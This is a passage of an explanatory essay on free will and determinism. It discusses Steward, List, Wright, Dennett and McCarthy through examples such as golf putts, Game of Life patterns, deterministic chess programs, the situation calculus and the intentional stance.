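Steward agrees with Dennett that the narrow method is the wrong way to judge everyday claims about what could have happened, but she thinks the broad method is wrong too. Suppose a driver takes a bad route and says, "I could have turned left at that junction." To check this, the driver recalls that no sign forbade a left turn, nothing blocked the road, and nobody was holding a gun to her head. She is thinking about the actual junction, not other possible worlds.

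Sometimes we do add an "if". Suppose a duck quacked as Austin was putting, and a friend says he could have holed the putt if the duck had not quacked. Dennett's method is to look at similar worlds without the quack and see what happens in them. Steward works through the possible results.

| Austin holes the putt in | What this supports |
|---|---|
| all the similar worlds without the quack | he would have holed it |
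| most of them | he would very likely have holed it |
| some of them | he might have holed it |

The friend means that Austin had the skill, which is different from all of these. A beginner might have holed the putt by luck. Conversely, suppose the quack made Austin want to try the putt. Without it, he probably would not have tried, and so would not have holed it, but he still could have. Asking what Austin *could* do in the other worlds does not help either. If we need other worlds to find out what he could do in this one, we will need still more for those, and so on without end.

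On Steward's own account, "Austin could have holed that putt" means that Austin had, at the time, an ability that made it likely that he would hole it. He was a good golfer on good form, the putt was short, and the wind was light. These facts about the actual world were still true when he missed. So Austin was right that he could have holed it in conditions precisely as they were. Steward thinks it makes no sense to ask whether his ability would have led to success if everything had been exactly as it was, since "if" introduces a supposition and here there is nothing to suppose. The only question left is whether he in fact holed it.

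Her account makes better sense of Austin's "further experiments" than Dennett's does. Ten more putts are evidence of the skill Austin had when he missed, even though they do not recreate the conditions of the miss. Similarly, the arrangement of construction A's cells lets it survive most gliders, and the actual A has that arrangement even in the world where a glider in lane 8 destroys it. We find out about this feature from the other nine worlds.

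But the ability that Steward's account ascribes to Austin is one he could have in a deterministic world. A deterministic golfing machine could be good at short putts, on form and out of the wind, and still miss one. Yet Steward concludes that determinism is inconsistent with many everyday claims about what could have happened, and that we would need a very good reason to think it might be true. For this conflict, she needs a "could" that is about events, not abilities. She relies on our conviction that things in general could have gone differently, but her account of ability does not explain what that conviction means. She also acknowledges that she says little about opportunities, such as the driver's chance to turn left. And it would be surprising if the way we talk about putts and junctions could give us much evidence about whether physics is deterministic.

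The Life example also needs this other "could", because "the glider could have wrecked A" does not attribute an ability to A. Here Steward returns to the definition of determinism. If there is exactly one physically possible future, and A survives in it, the wreck was never possible. So, she argues, Dennett must either deny that A avoided anything or accept that A avoided something that could not have happened. Either way, the repaired argument fails to derive alternative possibilities from avoidance.

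### Possibility at different levels

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012), the philosopher Christian List argues that a person in a deterministic world can have several genuinely possible actions. He credits Dennett with inspiring much of this view, but says that one might find the broad method "somewhat ad hoc", since it allows worlds slightly different from the actual one without defining how different they can be. His own proposal has a rule for choosing the worlds.

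He defines determinism in terms of histories, where a history specifies the complete state of a world at every time:

```
For all possible histories h and h′ and every time t:
if h and h′ are the same up to t, then h = h′
```

Histories of this kind never branch. But we can describe the world more coarsely, lumping many physical states together. In psychology, for example, an enormous number of arrangements of atoms would count as a man standing in his kitchen and wanting coffee. Two physical histories may differ from the start but have the same coarse description until noon, when he makes coffee in one and tea in the other. The coarse history branches at noon, although neither physical history does.

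In the ten Life worlds, A's starting grids all differ at the cell level, so there is no shared history that could branch. If we describe all ten worlds as "a glider is approaching A", they share a single history until the glider arrives. The history then splits into one branch where A survives and one where it doesn't. List counts an outcome as possible if it happens in some history that has the same coarse description up to now. Here his rule selects the same ten worlds as the broad method, and it gives a principled reason for selecting them.

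The incompatibilist assumes, without saying so, that if only one course of events is physically possible, only one action is possible for the agent. List calls this the linking assumption. He argues that it is not generally true, because what is possible for an agent depends on the psychological description, not the physical one.

List thinks his opponents misunderstand the ordinary word "can". He borrows an idea from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who holds that "can" always comes with an unspoken "in view of" something. We can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of our bank balance. In one of Kratzer's stories, a judge wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, and a philosopher tells him the question makes no sense, because given the whole situation the murderer could not have. But the judge was asking about only certain aspects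 of the situation. List says, similarly, that "Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar" is normally a claim about Brutus's capacities as an agent, not about the full physical history of the world.

He also objects to accounts that explain "could have" by what would happen if someone tried. A man might have an obsession so deep that he can never even try to do anything else. It may still be true that he would succeed if he tried, but we would not say that he could do otherwise. Steward denies that having an ability just means that some "if" statement is true, but her explanation of Austin's remark also mentions what would have happened if he had tried, so she too has to account for this man. In List's account, the man's obsession is part of his psychological state, and his history does not branch.

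The account can seem to turn choices into accidents. If Martin Luther's psychological state was consistent both with defying the Church and with backing down, his defiance may seem mere luck. List replies that an action can be possible for someone without being reasonable for him. Luther could have backed down, but only defiance fitted his convictions, so it was still his own choice.

One drawback is that whether people have free will depends on what psychologists find. List says that if they discovered a deterministic theory of human behaviour at the psychological level of description, people would lack free will in his sense. He does not expect this, because genes, upbringing and social background explain only part of the variation in people's behaviour.

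The account may also miss what incompatibilists are worried about. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, points out that List supports his view by appeal to decision theory, which explains people's behaviour by assuming that they choose from a set of options. List argues that we should believe in those options, as we believe in electrons, because our best theories need them. Wright accepts this as far as explanation goes. But decision theorists are not trying to find out whether anyone deserves blame, and explaining a practice does not justify it, just as an anthropologist can explain an ancient religion without giving anyone a reason to join it.

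Wright also argues that physical facts affect what we are willing to call possible. Suppose determinism is true, and a man in London is wondering on Friday night whether to visit a friend in Manchester. On Saturday he stays at home. It was already settled on Friday that the atoms of his body would be in London all weekend. He cannot go to Manchester without them, so Wright finds it hard to believe that the man could have gone.

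To support this, Wright describes a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom goes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surround. An observer who sees only the lights can say before each firing that either might come on. But if a detector shows that an atom is heading for the slit, it seems wrong to go on saying that the green light could come on. Similarly, once we know that the glider is in lane 5, we are reluctant to say that it can still wreck A.

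List has a good answer to the version with the detector. A reading on a display is a large-scale fact that belongs in the coarse description, so the history after the reading no longer branches. The version with hindsight is harder for him. In that version nobody has measured the atom when the red light comes on, and we learn afterwards that this atom was always going to pass through the slit. On List's view it is still true that the green light could have come on. Some readers will accept this, as they would accept that a coin that landed heads could have landed tails. But a person who wonders whether he could really have gone to Manchester may want a stronger sense of "could have" than the one that applies to the coin.

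Life raises its own difficulty about how coarse the description should be. "A glider is approaching A" leaves out the lane, but "a glider is approaching A in lane 5" is also a pattern-level description, and under it the history does not branch. List's test is to use our best theory of the subject. For Life constructions, that is the theory builders use, and builders care a great deal about lanes, since one lane can make the difference between a working eater and an empty grid. By List's test, then, the wreck of A in lane 5 was probably not possible.

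Even where a pattern-level history branches, the branches are not options for the pattern. List notes that a coarse description can also produce ordinary randomness in a deterministic world, as it does in the physics of gases, and nobody thinks a gas has choices. Options in his sense belong to agents, whose behaviour we explain by their beliefs, their preferences and the actions available to them. We don't need such an explanation for an eater, because it has only one reaction to a glider and doesn't compare alternatives.

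## Deterministic chess programs and the step from avoiding to choosing

An eater reacts to a glider in the one way its shape allows. A chess program whose queen is under attack lists the legal moves, works out where each could lead, and plays the one with the best score. It is as deterministic as the eater, since a computer's state and input determine its next state. But unlike the eater, it seems to choose. Dennett and McCarthy both use chess programs to argue that choosing is compatible with determinism, though they disagree about how much a system must do to count as choosing.

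### A tournament that repeats itself

Taylor and Dennett imagine two chess programs, A and B, playing each other repeatedly on one computer. If nothing varied, they would play the same game every time, and a spectator would learn little about which program was better. So the programs use a random number generator at certain points, such as when two moves have equal scores. The games then differ, and a spectator can learn a good deal about both programs by watching a long series of them.

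The generator is only pseudo-random, meaning that it follows a fixed rule whose results look patternless to anyone who doesn't know it. A toy generator could store a number from 0 to 15. To get the next number, it multiplies the current one by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it produces this sequence:

```
6  1  8  11  10  5  12  15  14  9  0  3  2  13  4  7
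T  T  H  H   H   T  H   H   H   H  T  T  T  H   T  T
```

The second line treats numbers from 8 upwards as heads and the rest as tails. It looks much like sixteen coin tosses, but the generator is now back at 7, so the next sixteen will be the same. Restarting the generator from 7 will also produce the same sixteen. Serious generators store much larger numbers and take far longer to repeat, but they also produce the same sequence from the same start.

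Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, a page critical of Taylor and Dennett's argument, quotes them as saying that if you restart the computer and run the same program, "exactly the same variegated series of games would spin out." The tournament is therefore a small deterministic world full of different games. Anyone with a computer can build this world and, unlike our own, rerun it from the beginning.

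### Could A have castled?

Castling moves the king to safety beside one of its rooks, and a player may castle only if neither piece has moved. Suppose that in game 12 program A reaches a position where castling and a rook move have equal scores. The generator comes up tails, so A moves the rook and later loses. Could A have castled?

If we restart the computer and rerun the tournament, A moves the rook in game 12 every time. Taylor and Dennett would instead look at similar situations, as they do with Austin's putt. We can create these by setting up the position from game 12 with a different number in the generator. A castles whenever the toss comes up heads, so it could have castled.

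Program B might instead fail to castle because its scoring formula ignores king safety, so castling always scores lower than some other move. In that case, no number from the generator would make B castle, and only a change to its program would help. A third possibility is that the king has already moved, which makes castling illegal.

| Situation | Is castling legal? | Would another generator number lead to castling? | Does the program castle after an exact restart? |
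|---|---|---|---|
| A, with two equal scores | yes | yes | no |
| B, which ignores king safety | yes | no | no |
| Either program, after its king has moved | no | no | no |

The exact restart gives the same answer in all three rows, so it does not distinguish bad luck from a bad program or an illegal move. The other two columns do distinguish these cases, and they match two ordinary uses of "could". David McAllester, an AI researcher quoted in Computational Complexity's *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005), says that a computer "could" make a move if the move is a legal option for it. Although B could have castled in this sense, it could not have in Taylor and Dennett's sense, and a programmer trying to improve B needs to know that.

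Philosophical Disquisitions describes each game in the tournament as a possible world that reveals something about what the programs can do, but the games all actually take place, one after another, on the same computer. They are better evidence of ability than golfers usually have, because A's code stays the same from one game to the next, while a golfer like Austin gets tired. This also fits Steward's view that an ability is a feature of the actual world. A's ability to castle in such positions lies in its code, and we find out about it from the other games.

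Suppose A wins all thousand games of the tournament. The computer's starting state and instructions caused A to win every time, but the same would have been true of B if B had won every time, so this doesn't explain why A is the better player. We need an explanation based on A's design. Perhaps A looks two moves further ahead. We can check by starting the generator from other numbers, which leaves A winning, and then by cutting A's search by two moves, which might stop it winning.

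This fits Taylor and Dennett's view that an event's cause is what was necessary for it, not merely what was sufficient. The computer's complete starting state was sufficient for A to win game 500, but it wasn't necessary, because A wins from other starting states too. They make the same point about President Kennedy's assassination. If determinism is true, the state of the universe just after the big bang was sufficient for it, but knowing this would not help anyone find out who was responsible. A reader of Philosophical Disquisitions objected that Oswald's shot was not necessary either, since someone else might have killed Kennedy. That is right, but what counts as necessary depends on which alternatives we include. If we compare only versions of A that are otherwise the same, its deeper search was necessary for its wins, though a better scoring formula might also have won the games.

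Taylor and Dennett use this to reject the idea that nobody in a deterministic universe can deserve credit or blame for causing anything. The chess example only partly supports them. A's design explains A's wins, and the explanation can properly stop at A, but people who want to congratulate someone will congratulate the programmers. Incompatibilists who worry about the ultimate sources of our actions will say that praise for people should likewise go back beyond the people themselves.

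### What true randomness would add

Suppose we replace the generator with a Geiger counter and let radioactive decay break ties between equally scored moves. Taylor and Dennett argue that indeterminism "adds nothing in the way of worthwhile possibilities, opportunities, or competences". A would still beat B for the same reasons, and would still castle about half the time in positions like the one in game 12. Spectators could not tell from the games which device was in use.

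Information Philosopher replies that there would be real differences, since the tournament would no longer repeat after a restart and its starting state would not contain enough information to determine how the games went. The site also cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who showed that a pseudo-random sequence contains no more information than the algorithm that generates it. A powerful enough computer could therefore work out the algorithm from the sequence, which is why pseudo-random numbers can make secret codes vulnerable.

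This matters in some games. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to be unpredictable, and someone who relied on the toy generator would lose every round to an opponent who had worked out its rule. So "adds nothing" is too strong as a general claim, but the player needs only a sequence that this opponent cannot predict. Dennett later put this in terms of privacy, arguing in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019) that people who want to avoid becoming someone's puppet have to keep their thinking private, and that many have inflated this sensible wish into a desire for absolute unpredictability.

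Information Philosopher's *Dennett's Indeterminism Challenge* adds that if evolution ran on pseudo-random variation, it would be more plausible that an intelligent designer had foreseen all its results. Even if so, this would give some people a reason to hope that nature is truly random, but it isn't evidence of what randomness would do for a chess player or a person.

True randomness need not do harm either. Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, imagines a space pirate who will destroy the world unless you answer three questions correctly. You answer on a device with buttons for your fingers and pedals for your feet, and a quantum event decides which one you must use for each answer. Nobody could have predicted your movements, but you deserve full credit for saving the world because your knowledge determined every answer. The Geiger counter would likewise do no harm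 to A's play, provided that it decides only between moves that A already rates as equally good.

In his interview with Reason, Dennett uses his lightning example to argue that we have more freedom if determinism is true, because we can better judge what will happen next. This seems to confuse determinism with predictability. If a hidden deterministic generator timed the lightning, people crossing the field would be no better off than if the strikes were random. They need warning signs they can read, and a world with a little true randomness could have those just as well.

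### Greedy John

The tournament shows that a deterministic program can have abilities. But a batter's reflex to duck is also an ability, and it doesn't involve choosing. McCarthy tried to say exactly what choosing requires beyond ability. His "simple deterministic free will" is a process with two parts. The first works out which actions are possible and what each would lead to. The second picks the action whose consequences the agent prefers, and the agent then does it.

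He writes this in the situation calculus, a logical language that AI researchers use for reasoning about actions. A situation is a state of affairs at a moment, and Result(a, s) is the situation that would follow if action a took place in situation s. The two central formulas, for an agent with two possible actions, look like this in slightly simplified form:

```
Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) =
    a1   if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s))
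    a2   otherwise

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)
```

Prefers(actor, s1, s2) means that the actor prefers situation s1 to s2. The first formula turns that preference into a choice of action, and the second makes the chosen action the one that happens.

McCarthy's example is a man he calls greedy John, who has two possible actions, A1 and A2, in situation S0. A1 would leave him with two million dollars and A2 with one million:

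```
Result(A1, S0) = S1        Wealth(John, S1) = $2,000,000
Result(A2, S0) = S2        Wealth(John, S2) = $1,000,000

For any situations s and s′:
if Wealth(John, s) > Wealth(John, s′), then Prefers(John, s, s′)
```

John is richer in S1 than in S2, so he prefers S1. Choose therefore gives A1, and John does A1. If A2 had led to three million dollars, he would have done A2 under the same formulas. If the two sums had been equal, he would have preferred neither and done A2, the action Choose gives under "otherwise". A chess program could use its generator to break such a tie instead.

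The facts about Result alone form what McCarthy calls a nondeterministic theory. They specify what would follow from each action but not which action John takes. Adding the formulas for Choose and Occurs specifies the action he takes. A deterministic process therefore contains a nondeterministic theory as one of its parts. McCarthy thinks the feeling of free will arises because people can observe the stage at which they have identified several possible actions but cannot yet infer from the theory they are using which one they will take.

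John can work out Result(A2, S0) without contradiction even though determinism allows only A1. McCarthy points out that the situations an agent computes are rough sketches of the world, in this case a man and his bank balance. A complete description of S0 would include John's greed and his nerve cells, and would leave only one possible action. John's sketch omits those, much as List's psychological descriptions omit the atoms.

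A chess program does the same thing with more branches. Suppose it can take a pawn with its queen or make a quiet knight move. Taking the pawn gains one point, but a good reply captures the queen, which is worth nine, leaving a total of minus eight. After the knight move, the best reply leaves the score at zero. The program assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so it compares minus eight with zero and moves the knight. It has avoided losing its queen, a loss that appeared only in its calculations, and it did so before its opponent had made any threatening move. The Life patterns that survive gliders and the trained Lenia patterns cannot do this, because they respond only once something has touched them.

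### Blinking, and looking the answer up

McCarthy compares his idea with Dennett's by imagining a species that has eyes but no blink reflex. Sometimes an object hits one of these animals in the eye and injures it. If the species evolves a blink reflex, many of those injuries become evitable in Dennett's sense. But blinking doesn't involve comparing options, so the reflex doesn't give the animals free will in McCarthy's sense. An animal that decided whether to enter some bushes by weighing what it might find there against the danger of getting hit in the eye would be both avoiding harm and choosing.

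Greedy John chooses without avoiding anything. Neither of his actions threatens him, and McCarthy points out that the choice between them is symmetrical, so there is no need to say which is the normal course of events. Avoiding can also occur without choosing, since a world could fill with better and better avoiders that only blink or flinch and never make a choice.

Choosing is not always better, because it takes time. McCarthy observes that the purpose of practice is often to replace comparison with an automatic response. A good pianist, for example, no longer decides which finger to use. The batter with half a second to duck is much better off with a reflex.

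The other contrast is between two tic-tac-toe programs that make the same moves. A typical program looks at each square it could take, works out how the game might continue, and picks the best move. But the game has fewer than six thousand possible positions, so a programmer could instead store the right move for each one. This second program would look up the current position and make the stored move. Only the program that searches has simple deterministic free will, even though an opponent could not tell the two apart.

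Some real chess programs play without comparing moves. The computer scientist Ken Thompson built programs that play endgames with five or fewer pieces perfectly by looking up moves in a table. A computer makes such a table by working backwards. It starts with all the positions that are already checkmate, finds the positions one move before them, and continues until it has covered every position with those pieces.

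The computer that built the table had to compare the alternatives in every position, but it did so in a separate process that may have finished years before. The table program computes no consequences when it moves. The blink reflex also has a history in which alternatives competed, since animals that blinked left more descendants than those that did not. But natural selection acted on what happened to real eyes, whereas the computer only calculated what would happen.

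McCarthy concludes that whether a system has this kind of free will depends on its structure as well as its behaviour. The size of the problem often gives a clue to the structure. Nobody could store a move for every position in full chess, so a program that plays whole games well must be doing something other than looking up complete positions. McCarthy conjectures that successful chess programs must have at least simple deterministic free will.

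Newer programs make that conjecture harder to assess. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind described a neural network that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It rates each legal move in the current position, and the program plays the highest-rated one. McCarthy had considered a similar version of his formulas, in which the agent has preferences between actions instead of between their results. He doubted this was needed, because he could not see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except through what the actions lead to. A network that rates moves directly does compare alternatives, but it need not compute the position each would produce. Under McCarthy's main definition, it would have to predict consequences internally to count as choosing, and an observer cannot tell from its moves alone whether it does.

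Animals present the same difficulty, and McCarthy proposed an experiment for apes. An ape pushes a lever to the left or right, which knocks a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles and lands either with the ape or with a rival. The ape can see all the baffles, and each has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If the ape practised on 32 arrangements and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks it would be reasonable to conclude that it was predicting the bounces.

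This would rule out a memorised table, since the ape would never have seen the new arrangements, but it might not rule out a shortcut. Depending on the layout, for example, an ape might do well by watching only the last baffle. For frogs, McCarthy suggests looking at brain activity. He would give up his belief that frogs don't compare if the part of a frog's brain that responds to the taste of a fly became weakly active for each of two flies in turn, and the frog then consistently picked one according to its taste.

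### How much complexity does choosing need?

According to McCarthy, Dennett holds that a system must be complex to have free will, while McCarthy thinks greedy John may be about as simple as a system with free will can be. In *Freedom Evolves*, complexity lets freedom arise from parts that have none. Brincker quotes a passage in which Dennett calls it an illusion that "the whole cannot be freer than its parts". Dennett thinks there was no first free creature, just as there was no first mammal, so he sees no need for a definition that a tic-tac-toe program either meets or fails.

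In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996), Dennett applies the intentional stance to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He calls its beliefs and desires "skeletal versions" of human ones and asks whether they would be enough for criminal guilt. He answers "not quite", though he finds it hard to say what is missing as long as we look only at the chessboard. Deep Blue cannot, for example, think of cheating.

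In *Higher Games*, an article he wrote for MIT Technology Review ten years after the match, Dennett also rejects the claim that Deep Blue's brute-force search was entirely unlike what Kasparov was doing. As far as we know, he says, Kasparov's brain is also searching on a massive scale. A chess master who commented on McAllester's argument at Computational Complexity gives some support to this. He once told McAllester that he usually considers two or three moves in a position, and McAllester could not believe the number was so low. The master later suspected that his brain briefly takes in all the legal moves without his noticing, while programs discard most moves within milliseconds.

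McCarthy would count quickly discarding an action as part of deciding. He notes that people often drop obviously bad actions first and treat only the rest as things they can do. Someone reminded of a dropped action may reply, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't, because…", which uses "can" in two senses in one sentence.

McCarthy and Dennett disagree largely because they ask different questions. McCarthy asks whether a process compares consequences at all, and a simple criterion is best for that because we can check it by reading a program. Dennett asks when a creature has the kind of freedom that supports praise and blame. McCarthy agrees that praise and blame need more structure than his formulas contain. The formulas describing John, for instance, fix his greed and give him no way to ask whether he should be so greedy. McCarthy does think that an old legal test of insanity, whether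 the accused was unable to understand the nature and consequences of his acts, uses essentially his own criteria. But understanding one's acts in this way only removes an excuse. John understands the consequences of his actions, and it would still be silly to blame him.

McCarthy also treats freedom as a matter of degree when he compares the situations that agents face. He calls one situation at least as free as another if every condition that a single action could bring about in the second could also be brought about by a single action in the first. Driving to work instead of cycling leaves you freer in this sense, since you can also shop on the way home. Often neither of two situations is at least as free as the other, because each allows something that the other doesn't. People sometimes want fewer options, as when an army burns its bridges because it fears what it might prefer later.

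### Options on a list

McAllester argues that a chess program shows free will to be compatible with determinism, because having free will just means having options. One commenter replied that a thrown rock would then have free will too, since it "has the option" of going one way or another and its angle and speed "choose" the path. McCarthy's definition excludes the rock, because the rock doesn't compute where the other paths lead or compare them. McAllester's definition is more open to this kind of objection, because a program that only looks up its moves also has legal moves available.

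Incompatibilists have a better objection. The program's list includes castling, but listing a move does not make it open. Given the state of the computer in game 12, A was always going to move the rook. A reader of Philosophical Disquisitions explains that an incompatibilist would not accept imagined worlds as real alternatives because "you can't really choose to go to them". Fischer would say the same of any path that does not branch off the actual past.

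They are right that representing an option is not enough. A buggy program might list castling after its king had moved, and the referee program would reject the move. The compatibilist therefore also has to say how the listed options connect with what happens. In game 12, castling was legal, nothing would have blocked it, and A would have castled if its comparison had come out the other way. The buggy program's castling would have been rejected even if it had scored highest. A deterministic computer can list moves of both kinds, so determinism does not remove the difference between rejecting an option and never having had it.

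A chess program that skipped its search because its move was already determined would play terribly, since the search determines the move.

An incompatibilist will object that A's comparison could not have come out the other way. In his 2017 paper, Dennett considers a version of this objection from the writer Sam Harris, who says that criminals were free not to commit their crimes only if they could have resisted with the universe, including their brains, in exactly the same state. Dennett replies, as he did about Austin's putt, that we learn nothing about an ability by replaying identical conditions. The exact restarts of game 12 support his reply.

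Harris was mainly concerned with blame for particular acts in particular conditions, not with testing abilities. He thinks it unfair to blame someone who could not have acted differently in exactly those conditions. The tournament cannot settle whether he is right about fairness, but we can change it to give A the second possible future he finds missing. If a Geiger counter replaced the generator, exactly the same past could have led A either to castle in game 12 or to move the rook. A would have no more control over which happened than it has with the toy generator.

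Libertarians can accept this and say that open futures are necessary but not sufficient for free will. They then have to say what a person has that program A with a Geiger counter lacks. Compatibilists can also require most of the obvious candidates, such as caring how the game turns out or being able to reconsider one's aims.

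## Computers in the Life world that ascribe goals to each other

A chess program that leaves a pawn alone because taking it would lose the queen is guessing that its opponent wants to win and will spot the reply. Predicting a Life world doesn't require such guesses, because the rule and the starting grid determine everything that happens. But in 1975, almost thirty years before *Freedom Evolves*, McCarthy argued that computers inside a Life world would have to make such guesses about each other, even if they knew the rule and the whole starting grid.

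### McCarthy's robots

McCarthy's note, *The "Life" cellular automaton* (1975), treats Life as a simplified model of the whole world. Some Life patterns can work as computers and also copy themselves. In a longer paper, *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he calls such patterns Life robots. He supposes that someone programs several of them to study their world, communicate, and pursue goals, sometimes together and sometimes in competition.

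Each robot can know the physics of its world, because the rule is short. It can also know the starting grid, if the builder gives it a strip of cells that encodes a list of the live cells. McCarthy has the strip list only the live cells outside itself, because a strip that also had to describe itself would need to be longer, and the added cells would need describing too, without end. The robot knows the code, so it can work out what the strip looks like.

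A robot can therefore calculate what the grid looks like at any step, but only slowly. Suppose it takes 1,000 steps to work out one step of its world. After a million steps it has reached step 1,000, so it is 999,000 steps behind, and the gap keeps growing. The grid it calculates includes its own past self, which at step 1,000 had just finished calculating step 1.

A cleverer method might be faster, and one exists for a lone glider, but McCarthy argues that no fast method can work for every grid. If one did, somebody could build a robot that uses it to predict whether the robot will release a glider at step ten million and then does the opposite, so the method would be wrong about that robot. He says a detailed proof would resemble the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

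So a robot that has to deal with others needs a quicker way to predict them than working out the physics. McCarthy claims it will have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to them and assume that "they will act in ways that they believe will achieve their goals". He admits he has no idea how to prove this.

The disobedient robot does not prove it either. It rules out a fast method that works for every grid, but a robot only has to predict the few other robots it meets, and some of those may be simple. If robot A has a copy of B's program and is the faster computer, A could predict B by running the program. A might also be able to use a rule that mentions no beliefs, such as "B releases a glider whenever it receives two".

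In his 1979 paper, McCarthy gives practical reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have its complete listing. The program's current state usually can't be observed from outside. Simulating the program and its surroundings may be a billion times too slow. A statement about what a program believes can also cover cases that no finite number of simulations would. He grants that ascribing mental qualities is perhaps never logically required, even for people.

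A better reason is that the robots need to compare possible actions, including ones they won't take. To decide whether to offer B a share of some territory or threaten it, A needs to know how B would react to each. But the starting grid and the rule allow A to do only one of these things, so even an instant simulation of the actual world would show B's reaction only to that one. A needs a theory in which it can change its own action and hold everything else fixed.

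McCarthy thinks we use theories like this all the time. A ski instructor says that a pupil would not have fallen if he had bent his knees. On McCarthy's account, this gets its meaning from a theory of skiing in which we can change the knees and keep the rest the same, without imagining a whole alternative universe. Similarly, a theory of B's beliefs and goals lets A vary its offer while keeping B's goals fixed. Other theories might also work, but this one is natural for a robot whose builders gave it goals.

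Knowing Life's rule would not tell a robot what the other robots are like. A large enough square of Life cells can imitate a cell of any other cellular automaton, so there are infinitely many ways to build a robot. McCarthy lists four ways a robot could get its theory of the others. Its builder could put the theory in at the start, or the robot could learn it from experience and teach it to others. The robot could also derive the theory from the rule and the starting grid, or study how robots are made out of cells, which McCarthy calls experimental "biology".

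He concludes that much of human mental structure is not an accident of evolution, because any successful problem solver would need it. An unproved claim about imaginary robots is weak support for such a broad conclusion. In the 1975 note, he makes the more modest and secure point that the question of how mental qualities relate to physical states arises even "in physical systems of the most determinate kind possible".

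### The intentional stance

Dennett turned the same way of predicting things into a theory of what it is to have beliefs. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes three strategies for prediction, including the physical stance and the design stance. From the physical stance, you work out what something will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume it will do what it is designed to do. For example, you can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it contains springs or chips, but you will be wrong if someone has filled it with liquid helium.

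The intentional stance takes four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. As a rule, this means the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it.
3. Work out what it ought to want, starting with basics such as survival.
4. Predict that it will do what furthers those aims if its beliefs are true.

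Suppose a Life robot has received signals showing that gliders keep wrecking whatever it builds to the north. It ought to believe that the north is dangerous and to want its constructions to last, so we can predict in a few seconds, without tracking individual cells, that it will build somewhere else.

Dennett recommends this as a method, but he also claims that a believer is simply any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way. McCarthy ascribes beliefs almost as freely. He ascribes exactly three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and admits that he does so partly to provoke people.

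### A chess player three kilometres wide

*Real Patterns* applies the intentional stance to a machine inside Life. Dennett cites Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing pattern containing a universal computer would need about ten trillion cells. At a millimetre per cell, a screen showing the whole pattern would be three kilometres across. From far enough away to see all of it, the pattern would look like "a hazy glow, like a galaxy". Dennett supposes that the computer is playing chess against itself. An observer who guesses this can describe the glow in two further ways.

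| Description | What the observer keeps track of | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps | nothing, if the observer makes no slips |
| Computer | symbols and machine states | debris breaks the machine |
| Chess player | the position, the legal moves and the reasons for them | debris breaks the machine, or the program plays badly |

Updating three trillion cells over 300,000 steps requires about a billion billion applications of the rule. At a billion a second, that would take nearly thirty years, while a decent chess player can look at the position and guess White's move in a minute.

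The intentional stance is less accurate than the cell-by-cell method, which would give the exact move. Dennett remarks in a footnote that in chess the stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves, which leaves three in a position with thirty. Guessing among three is still much better than picking one of thirty at random.

Since a pattern-level description can be wrong, Dennett has to explain how a pattern with exceptions can be real. His example is rows of dots that a program printed as alternating black and white bars with random noise added. Jones bets on the next dot by assuming plain bars and expects many mistakes. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but works harder for each bet. Both get rich, and Dennett takes this to show that both patterns are real. He adds that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns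 that astrologers find, "but only by selling the patterns to others".

This test makes the chess player in the glow real, since someone who bets on sensible moves will beat someone who bets at random.

### Is goal talk only a convenience?

An unlimited calculator would not need to ascribe goals to the machine. It could predict every move correctly by applying the rule to each cell, without mentioning chess. If we talk about the machine's goals only because we calculate slowly, then perhaps the goals are only an aid for slow observers.

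In a passage on a Lancaster University page, *The intentional stance*, Dennett considers Martians who can predict the whole human future from physics. He says they would still be missing "something perfectly objective". They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials. But the order would still have gone through if he had dialled with his other hand or asked a colleague to call. Someone who knows only the finger movements does not know which changes would have affected the order.

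Dennett makes a similar point about a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its colour or lettering will matter less than changing its meaning to readers. Anyone can test this by swapping signs, so he concludes that meaning has causal power.

The calculator could also simulate every way of dialling and record that the order goes through each time. But to state what the cases on this very long list have in common, it would need some equivalent of "he decided to buy the shares". So we depend on talk of goals because we are slow, but the regularity it describes would be there for a fast observer too. This is a good answer to the objection that goals are only a convenience, though it leaves open whether fitting the regularity is all there is to having a goal.

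Realists about belief think successful prediction is only evidence that something has goals, and that having goals consists in something else. Dennett describes one such view, on which believing there is milk in the fridge is like having a virus, because it is a fact about your insides and other people can only make educated guesses about it from what you do. He associates a strong version with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who holds that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a kind of inner language.

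Suppose someone builds two endgame programs in a Life world that behave alike, though one searches for its moves and the other looks them up. A realist would care that only the first works out where its moves lead, while Dennett would care only as far as this affects what we can predict. Since nothing in a Life world is hidden, they could know the state of every cell in both machines and still disagree.

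Dennett replies that the order we find from the intentional stance need not be written down anywhere inside the agent. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and selection could likewise produce a brain that reasons well without storing rules for reasoning. He also accepts that two interpreters might ascribe different beliefs to a woman and predict her equally well over many years, yet disagree about whether she will kill herself. Even if she does, he says, the interpreter who predicted otherwise may reasonably call the error noise, and there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs was really hers.

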